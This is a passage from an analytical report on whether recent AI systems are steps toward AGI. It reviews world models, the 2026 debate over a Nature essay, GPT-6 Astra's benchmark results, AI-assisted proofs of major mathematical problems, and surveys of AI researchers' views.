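Here a is the action the machine takes, and z stands for anything it can't know in advance, such as which way the car in front will turn. Because the error measures the difference between summaries rather than pictures, the encoder can leave out the leaves. But it can also leave out everything else by producing the same numbers for every scene, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. LeCun prevents this by adding penalties that keep each number varying from scene to scene and keep the numbers from duplicating one another.

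The machine tries out sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted result best fits its goal and safety limits. LeCun wants it to plan at several levels. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level would plan to reach the airport and catch a flight, and a lower level would plan to go down to the street and find a taxi. DeepMind's MuZero also planned with a learned summary of its surroundings, but it learned that summary from game rewards, while JEPA can learn just by watching.

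Meta tested the idea in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories it had not trained in, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65 to 80 percent of attempts. This is evidence that a machine can learn useful physics from video. But moving a cup takes only a short plan, so these trials did not test the planning at several levels that LeCun considers essential. Google's robots, which ran on models built from its Gemini language models, could also handle unfamiliar objects. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on world models.

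### Genie 3

DeepMind also invests in world models, but in generative ones, which LeCun advises against. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a description into images of a scene that a user can move around in. It runs at 24 frames per second and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. LeCun had said in his lecture that generative methods do not work for images. Genie 3 weakens that claim, although a scene can look convincing without obeying the laws of physics.

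DeepMind called world models a key stepping stone on the path to AGI, because agents could train in an unlimited variety of simulated environments. This is a claim in the component sense, and there is a good argument for it. DeepMind's Atari agent and AlphaZero learned through enormous amounts of practice, which was possible only because computers can run games quickly and safely. A world model might let agents practice the same way in simulated kitchens and streets, but this would help only if what they learn there also works in the real world.

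The evidence since then is encouraging but narrow. DeepMind's agent SIMA could already carry out simple instructions in Genie 3's worlds, such as walking up to a named object. In November 2025, DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 could improve by practicing in those worlds. In February 2026, the self-driving car company Waymo said it had adapted Genie 3 to simulate rare events, such as a tornado on the road. These results support using world models to train agents for particular jobs, but they do not show that this training produces broad new abilities. SIMA 2 also relies on a Gemini model to understand instructions and reason about them, so its success is not evidence that language models are a dead end on the way to AGI.

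## Claims that AGI has arrived, 2026

Four professors at the University of California San Diego concluded in a Nature essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), that language models had already reached that level, and they called the evidence clear. At the time, LeCun was starting a company on the premise that language models would never get there. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made much the same claim as the professors in 2023, but the models of 2026 were harder to dismiss, and more of the argument was now about what terms such as "human-level intelligence" meant.

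### The essay in Nature

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, reports that they look for breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either, and they don't require a machine to work the way a brain does. In the words of Eddy Keming Chen, the philosopher who led the work, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

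Chen and colleagues reason from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. They argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They sort the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | What it takes | Do current models reach it? |
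|---|---|---|
| Turing test | basic literacy and adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not claimed, and few people reach it either |

The Turing tier is weak evidence of AGI, as ELIZA's score in Jones and Bergen's experiment showed, so the case depends mostly on the expert tier. The Olympiad results are well documented, but "competent practical reasoning" has no agreed test, and it covers much of what people do every day.

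The essay answers several objections by pointing to a person or imaginary being with the same supposed defect. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, so intelligence doesn't require moving a body. An Oracle of Delphi that answered questions accurately but never spoke first would still count as intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require goals of one's own. People have false memories, so invented facts don't disqualify a model. A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one, so it doesn't matter that models learn from far more examples than children do.

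Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* drew comments from many philosophers, most of them critical of these answers. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for physical skills as a bias toward humans, although their own definition has the same bias because it defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do. They could fix this by counting only intellectual tasks, as many definitions of AGI do, but then a model that qualifies might be unable to do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

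A worse problem with the chess example is that anyone who shares Chollet's definition of intelligence will think it assumes what it's supposed to prove. The two masters are equally good at chess, but I would bet on the fast learner to master another game sooner, and general intelligence is largely the ability to learn new tasks quickly.

Some philosophers were receptive. Martin Peterson found the essay fairly convincing, and in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that its conclusion had been true for more than two years. But because the essay mostly reinterpreted known results, it gave readers little reason to change their forecasts of what machines would be able to do next, even if it gave them a reason to use the word "AGI" differently.

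### Which disagreements are about facts

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus accused Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They said the term had always meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and cited Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition. That definition requires breadth but sets no conditions on how an agent works, so it fits poorly with their other complaint, that Chen and colleagues look only at behavior.

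They illustrate how behavior can mislead with a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could do it with pictures they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a newer example, from 2025, Loru and colleagues had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

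The news experiment is the better argument because it identifies a difference in process that also predicts a difference in results. Someone who relied on the model would make mistakes exactly where the evidence was poor. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical models that remained accurate without key inputs, which suggests that the models had found some shortcut to the answers.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They say that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but the studies they cite are from 2023. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. His forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

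Some of these disputes could end with an experiment, and others only if people agreed on a word.

| Question | Kind of dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models stay accurate on problems unlike their training data? | fact | problems written after training ended |
| Do they recognize when evidence is insufficient? | fact | more experiments like the one on news sources |
| Can they do most of a typical job? | fact | long trials in real workplaces |
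| Must an AGI have a body or its own goals? | definition | agreement about the term |
| Does slow learning disqualify a machine? | definition | agreement about the term |
| Does it matter how a machine arrives at its answers? | mostly definition | partly experiment, where the method predicts failures |

Philosophers concentrated on how a machine arrives at its answers. Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, imagined a table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. It would behave perfectly without being intelligent, so he concluded that behavior can't define intelligence. No such table could exist, because even if questions contained only 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin knows this and says his point is about the concept of intelligence.

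Maudlin is right about the concept. But Chen and colleagues treat behavior as evidence, and it does rule out the table, because no table that could produce the behavior would fit in the universe. Maudlin's other point is a stronger objection. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, which helps justify inferring what they understand from what they say. We know instead that engineers trained language models on human writing, so it's reasonable to want more evidence before drawing the same conclusion about them.

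Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, went further. He argued that people know language models work by predicting tokens, and that this explains their behavior without reference to intelligence. By his standard, establishing AGI would require showing behavior that the known mechanism can't fully explain. I think this standard is impossible to meet, since everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. Oddly, it would also mean that people lose their claim to intelligence once neuroscientists fully explain the brain. And saying that a model predicts tokens explains how it wrote a proof about as well as saying that neurons fire explains how a mathematician wrote one. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the essay's four writers, says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

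Other critics argue that AGI is impossible. The reason given in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a 2022 book, is that mathematics can't adequately model systems as complex as the human mind. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, published in October 2026, defends the same thesis against the objection that benchmark scores keep rising. It argues that the scores don't measure progress toward general intelligence.

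### GPT-6 Astra

In the spring, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a strong claim in the component sense. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI", and he considered the matter definitively settled. By then OpenAI had given up generating video to concentrate on such models.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports Brockman's prediction that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He was more cautious in remarks quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

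Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot (2026), after one in which he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on, so neither man was a disinterested judge. Neither gave a definition that anyone could check. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

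### Two scores on one test

The best evidence for Astra came from the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores because the organizers ran the model in two harnesses (software that manages the model's memory and attempts).

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, kept only the notes Astra wrote and discarded the rest of its reasoning after each request. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI designed for its own models. It kept the hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record became too long, it compressed the earlier part instead of discarding it.

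| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one.

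Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol got its score in the Standard harness, so the proper comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. The proper comparison still shows about an eightfold increase between two consecutive models.

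OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. In July 2026, it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that Sol scored about three times as high when it kept its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses measure different things. A person playing a game remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, so discarding a model's reasoning after every move is a strange handicap in a test of what it can learn. Keeping that reasoning reveals nothing about the games, and TNW notes that any developer can use the same features. But a company that picks the setup for its own model can't use the result to claim a lead over models tested in a different setup. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored only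 30.2 percent before it completed every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Some of Astra's apparent lead may therefore come from software that its rivals could also have.

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The organizers say they had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months of the benchmark's release.

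They were also struck by Astra's notes to itself, which used a compact shorthand it invented for each game to record where the objects were, how they affected one another and which actions it planned next. In a third setup, which let it run programs, Astra wrote one program to find a path through a maze full of guards, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then checked its predictions against what happened. This counts as a world model for the purpose of planning, but it is far from the physical understanding that LeCun wants, because the games' worlds are small grids that always respond to an action in the same way.

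ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. Chollet, a leading critic of language models, had founded ARC Prize to measure what they lacked, and he reviewed the statement before publication. The organization now accepted a language model as a large step in the closeness sense. Chollet had made his main concession over o3, but Astra had to explore and learn in games instead of solving static puzzles.

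Astra did less well on other tests. It scored 61, the same as Sol, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, though Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the day after the launch. Astra did worse than Sol on a set of tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI also changed several figures on its launch page after publication, including the rate at which Astra invented facts, which went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The ARC-AGI-3 result still stands, but these results make it hard to believe that Astra improved as much at everything, as Brockman's talk of a new era might suggest.

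### Astra against the older tests

The AGI Society, which represents the research community that grew up around the term, compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests on September 10. The comparison has large gaps. Nobody had given Astra a proper Turing test, for example, so the society used results from earlier GPT models. Among the practical tests, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on operating a computer and 41.4 percent on completing business workflows across several programs. A system that fails more than half of those workflows is unlikely to meet the economic standard in OpenAI's charter.

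The society also included ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up in 2024 for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help. Success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is relevant to the video game task, though commercial games are far more complicated, and OpenAI's use of Astra to check a new proof is relevant to the mathematics task. Neither result comes close to showing that Astra could do eight of the tasks.

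Forrester, a consulting firm that thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition on which GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which seem to Forrester closer to superintelligence. Hardly any human could write a prizewinning book, let alone do most of the other tasks as well. But Marcus had published the tasks well before Astra existed. He and Brundage also presented success at them as strong evidence of AGI. On that reading, a machine could fail the tasks and still be an AGI, so Forrester's objection matters less.

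### Navier–Stokes

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a "forced" version of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. This was a more impressive claim than any benchmark score. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and the problem is whether smooth solutions always exist in three dimensions or whether the motion can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The institute's official statement allows a suitable smooth force in an example of breakdown, so a forced result could in principle qualify.

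Besides OpenAI, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted papers on the same day showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth force, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge works for Anthropic but did this research in a personal capacity.

The AGI Society wrote at the time that OpenAI's proof was still subject to independent scrutiny, and in November Bloomberg still described the problem as one that AI "may" have solved. The society also pointed out that a more capable internal model had found the proof, and that Astra had only helped to formalize and verify it. The proof was therefore not evidence that Astra was an AGI. Crediting one system with the achievements of several makes it look more general than it is. In October OpenAI posted hundreds more solutions to open problems,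 which also needed checking.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On Friday, November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, often described as the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. One way of stating it concerns Li(x), a standard formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are up to x. If P(x) is the true number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

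|P(x) − Li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π, for every x of at least 2,657

When x is one trillion, the right side is about 1.1 million. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to one trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,262, well within the limit. Computers can check individual cases, but only a proof can show that the limit holds for every number. Alpöge says his method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader version on which many other results in number theory depend.

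He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Roughly, Stepanov wanted to show that the number of solutions to an equation was limited, so he built a polynomial that was zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most ten solutions. To show that the zeros repeat, Stepanov used a form of calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which takes the place of one repetition.

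Alpöge says that he steered the work toward the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line." Accounts of his four-page note differ on who had the decisive idea. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with supplying the chain, a step that Alpöge expects will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Both accounts agree that Claude did crucial work and that a person chose the direction. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

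Claude's written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long to read, so Alpöge published only code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Reviewers therefore do not need to follow the reasoning to find out whether it is valid. But Lean checks only that the code proves the theorem stated in it. People still have to confirm that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code contains no extra assumptions or unfinished steps.

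The proof was checked quickly. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had verified the work on his own computer and knew of at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the 17 million lines of code a day after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* quoted James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, as "98 or 99 percent certain". The Clay institute had not accepted the proof. The institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove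 Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge made his announcement the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and he called the timing "horrible". Anyone can run the code to check that it is correct, whatever the company's interests. But the account of who thought of what rests on the word of an Anthropic employee. That account is what matters for AGI, because Claude finding the plan would be a different achievement from a brilliant specialist using Claude to carry out his own.

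If the proof holds and Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude contributed to the kind of breakthrough that Chen and colleagues placed in their superhuman tier, less than a year after they said that AGI didn't require it. The breakthrough would also have come early, since some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035, and Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might resolve it by 2050. Anyone who shared those expectations should then expect faster progress in mathematics.

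It is less clear how much the proof should change a forecast for AGI. Lean gives mathematics an automatic checker that is almost impossible to fool, which is what reinforcement learning needs most. A model could become superhuman at mathematics in Lean while remaining mediocre at jobs in which nobody can say for certain whether the work is right. The proof is therefore more likely than it first seems even if AGI is far away, which makes it weaker evidence that AGI is near. Unlike Deep Blue, though, Claude belongs to a kind of system that also writes programs and learns unfamiliar games.

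Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had said months earlier that solving open problems in mathematics would not establish general intelligence, so the proof did not contradict their position. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Bloomberg that a correct proof would be a big deal for AI. Sutherland was "both very nervous and very excited", and said mathematicians would need years to study the argument. Neither man called the proof a step toward AGI in that report.

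Shane Legg, who rejected the claim that the models of 2023 were AGI, has reportedly raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. By Bayes' rule, this means he treated the new evidence as about 1.9 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. The change is real but modest compared with Bengio's in 2023, and Legg already thought AGI by 2028 was as likely as not.

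## What surveys of researchers show

Most of the researchers quoted so far, including Shane Legg, are famous and may not share the views of the wider field. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of less prominent researchers. Since 2012 several groups have asked researchers when human-level AI will come, whether today's methods can produce it, or whether current systems are intelligent. Only one of these surveys included an almost direct question about whether recent advances were steps toward AGI.

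The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey between late 2012 and spring 2013, just after AlexNet's victory. They invited 549 people: participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. About 31 percent answered. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could pick as many as they liked. About 48 percent chose cognitive science, 40 percent neural networks, 37 percent faster hardware and 36 percent large datasets.

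AlexNet had combined the last three, but none of them had majority support among respondents. Neural networks were one of several popular candidates for a component of AGI. More than 40 percent of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, a small community with its own favorite methods, so the field as a whole might have ranked the approaches differently.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

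*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3, just after Gato and about six months before ChatGPT. Of the respondents who took a side, 57 percent agreed that recent work on large-scale models, for example in language modeling and reinforcement learning, amounted to "significant steps toward the development of AGI" (statement 3-2).

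The 57 percent includes some people who barely agreed, because the questionnaire had no neutral option and its instructions were to choose "weakly agree" when leaning even slightly that way. It excludes people who called the question ill-posed, felt they didn't know enough to answer or preferred not to say. Together they made up less than a fifth of respondents on every question.

Michael and colleagues deliberately gave no definition of AGI and told respondents to use the term as they thought the field should. They didn't define "step" either, so the 57 percent may include answers based on all three senses of the word.

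The survey also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement, choosing from five bands between 0 and 100 percent. On statement 3-2, the guesses were divided much as the answers were, so researchers knew that their field disagreed about this. They were much worse at guessing opinions about scale. Statement 2-1 was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, using the computing power and data that could exist this century, would solve any important practical problem in NLP. Respondents expected 47 percent to agree, but only 17 percent did, the largest error in the survey. The field's public arguments in 2022 made faith in scaling seem far more common than it was.

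Among respondents who thought AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, 74 percent agreed with statement 3-2, that recent work had brought significant steps toward AGI, compared with 37 percent of those who didn't. People who thought that a model trained only on text could understand language were also more likely to agree (the correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This correlation is consistent with Bender and Koller's octopus argument having influenced people, because someone who accepts the argument has less reason to see a larger text model as a step toward AGI.

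Enthusiasm for scaling doesn't seem to explain the result by itself. Michael and colleagues used a statistical method to find sets of answers that tended to vary together. The main set was about scaling and whether language models can understand. Seeing steps toward AGI was linked most strongly to a different set, which included the views that AGI is important and that releasing easily misused systems is unethical, as well as concern about the carbon footprint of training. Some people who thought the field was moving toward AGI were apparently uneasy about it. Both patterns were weak, accounting for only 12 and 6 percent of the variation in answers.

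The sample is the main reason for caution. Michael and colleagues tried to survey people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 such people and got answers from 327, or about 5 percent. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 57 percent would be about 5 points either way, but this sample wasn't random. More than a third of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. Fifty-eight percent were from the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main association, and 8 percent were from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26 percent of members.

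This imbalance may have raised agreement with statement 3-2, perhaps enough to turn a minority into a majority. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe, and people who thought so were more likely to agree with the statement.

### Why 76 percent doubted scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and a fifth in corporate research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

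The 76 percent is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, 36 percent chose the topic of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 percent chose robots and other embodied AI. If AGI was as popular as reasoning, the 76 percent represents about 200 people. The people who answered the AGI questions had also selected themselves twice, by taking the survey and by choosing the topic. The chapter on embodied AI includes a warning about this self-selection bias in its own results.

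Some press reports overstated the finding. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76 percent to all 475 respondents and described the question as one about scaling large language models, when it was about current AI approaches in general. The finding also doesn't show that respondents considered current models a dead end, because someone can think that scaling up current approaches won't be enough to reach AGI and still see them as a step toward it.

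RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84 percent of respondents to the AAAI survey thought neural networks alone would be insufficient for AGI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the "vast majority" gave this answer. Among those who answered the survey's questions on reasoning, 62 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules, as the expert systems of the 1980s did.

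This is close to what Gary Marcus has argued since 2018. Today's systems are hard to judge against this view, because a language model that writes and runs a program, or checks a proof in Lean, is already using symbolic tools, and there is no agreed way to express their share as a percentage. But a researcher who expects AGI to be half symbolic may expect the other half to be neural networks, which would make deep learning a component of AGI.

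### How the two results fit together

A majority for "significant steps" in 2022 and a larger majority against scaling in 2025 can look like a contradiction, or like a field that lost confidence. Neither conclusion is necessary, because many people held both views at the same time. In the 2022 survey, 57 percent saw significant steps toward AGI and 17 percent thought scaled-up existing techniques would be enough for NLP. Even if everyone in the 17 percent also belonged to the 57 percent, that leaves 40 percent who saw significant steps but didn't think scaling would be enough, even for language problems. (The figure is approximate, because slightly different people took a side on each statement.)

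Opinion may also have changed between the surveys, but the change can't be measured from these numbers because the two groups asked different questions of different people. AAAI's community includes specialists in logic and planning, who have spent their careers on methods that language models don't use. Their doubts may come from a professional interest in the older methods or from better knowledge of what the newer ones lack.

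In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 54 (52.4 percent) said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 23 (22.3 percent) said that it already existed. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, the margins of error would be about 10 and 8 percentage points, so the poll can't establish that a majority of researchers think AGI needs a breakthrough. It also doesn't measure how many think there has been a step toward AGI, since the 80 who didn't say that AGI existed could include both people who think GPT-6 Astra has brought AGI closer and people who think it hasn't.

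### Are current systems intelligent?

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the 303 researchers who gave complete answers, from fields including NLP, machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience, 29 percent agreed that "current LLM-based systems are intelligent."

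Højer and colleagues also gave respondents a list of possible criteria for intelligence and asked which ones mattered to them and which ones current systems lacked.

| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Missing from current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar kinds of problem | 74% | 32% |
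| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

For each ability, fewer respondents said that the systems lacked it than said that the systems weren't intelligent. Højer and colleagues think researchers hesitate to state definitively what current systems can't do, so respondents who didn't mark an ability as missing didn't necessarily think the systems had it. Still, only a third said that language models couldn't solve familiar kinds of problem. Few respondents treated a body as necessary for intelligence, although most of those who write about embodied AI do.

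A researcher who answers no to the question about current systems, but thinks that later ones built in a similar way could be intelligent, has still accepted the technology as a step toward AGI in the component sense. Respondents were less skeptical about future systems "based on a similar technology" than about current ones.

The roughly 16 percent of respondents who said that creating intelligent systems was one of their research goals were also more likely to call current systems intelligent. They may know the systems better, or want to believe that their work is succeeding, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Højer and colleagues recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the survey has no meaningful response rate, and many people who started it quit when the questions moved from their background to intelligence.

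### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

The best place to look for a step in the evidence sense is in the forecasts that the research group AI Impacts has gathered by asking researchers nearly the same questions several times. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They got 738 responses in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, when about 15 percent of those invited took part. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked others the same question about every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance.

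| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AlphaZero, the transformer and GPT-3 all appeared between 2016 and 2022, yet over that period the forecast for tasks moved by only one year and the forecast for occupations became later. Then, in little more than a year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years closer and the forecast for occupations moved 48 years closer. This is the best statistical evidence that language models changed the expectations of researchers in general, as they changed those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

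Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents why they gave their dates, so the shift can't be attributed to GPT-4 or any other single model. Public warnings about AI in the spring of 2023 may also have influenced the answers. Different people answered each time, and the 2023 survey covered four more conferences and journals. The additions probably made little difference, because respondents from them had similar opinions to the rest.

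The dates are much less trustworthy than the changes between surveys. A machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one, but the two dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how probable it was that machines would reach the goal by certain years, and the other half in which years it would reach certain probabilities. For the goal of doing every task, respondents given years put the 50 percent point 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away. Both versions appeared in every survey, so the difference between them can't easily explain why the forecasts changed.

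Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If someone said it had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same speed. The median of these projections was 19 years. Sixty percent said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, compared with 17 percent who said the first half. Most researchers therefore seem to think that their own area is moving toward human level, though human-level translation or vision isn't general intelligence.

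Some surveys ask researchers to predict whether experts will agree that AGI has been achieved. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* describes one from the fall of 2023, in which 231 experts and analysts split almost evenly on whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that it had. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts for the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80 percent, and the median year, assuming that it happened, was 2050. Experts who thought agreement on AGI by that definition was decades away could still regard GPT-3, o3 or any other system as a step toward it.

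### Who answered, and when

A low response rate matters if people who answer think differently from people who don't. Suppose that 57 percent of the 5 percent who answered the NLP survey saw steps toward AGI, but only 45 percent (an invented figure) of everyone else did. The share for the whole field would be just under 46 percent, short of a majority. The bias could also run the other way if people tired of hype were keener to respond. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare took part at similar rates, which is reassuring, but they couldn't compare the opinions of people who never answered.

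University researchers dominate several of these samples. They made up 73 percent of respondents to the NLP survey, and Højer and colleagues' sample had 240 academics and 59 people from industry. Sector can affect opinions considerably. In the NLP survey, 82 percent of academics said that private companies had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 percent of people in industry. Including more employees of the companies that build the largest models would not necessarily make a sample more reliable. They know those models better than most academics do, but they also have more to gain from calling them steps toward AGI.

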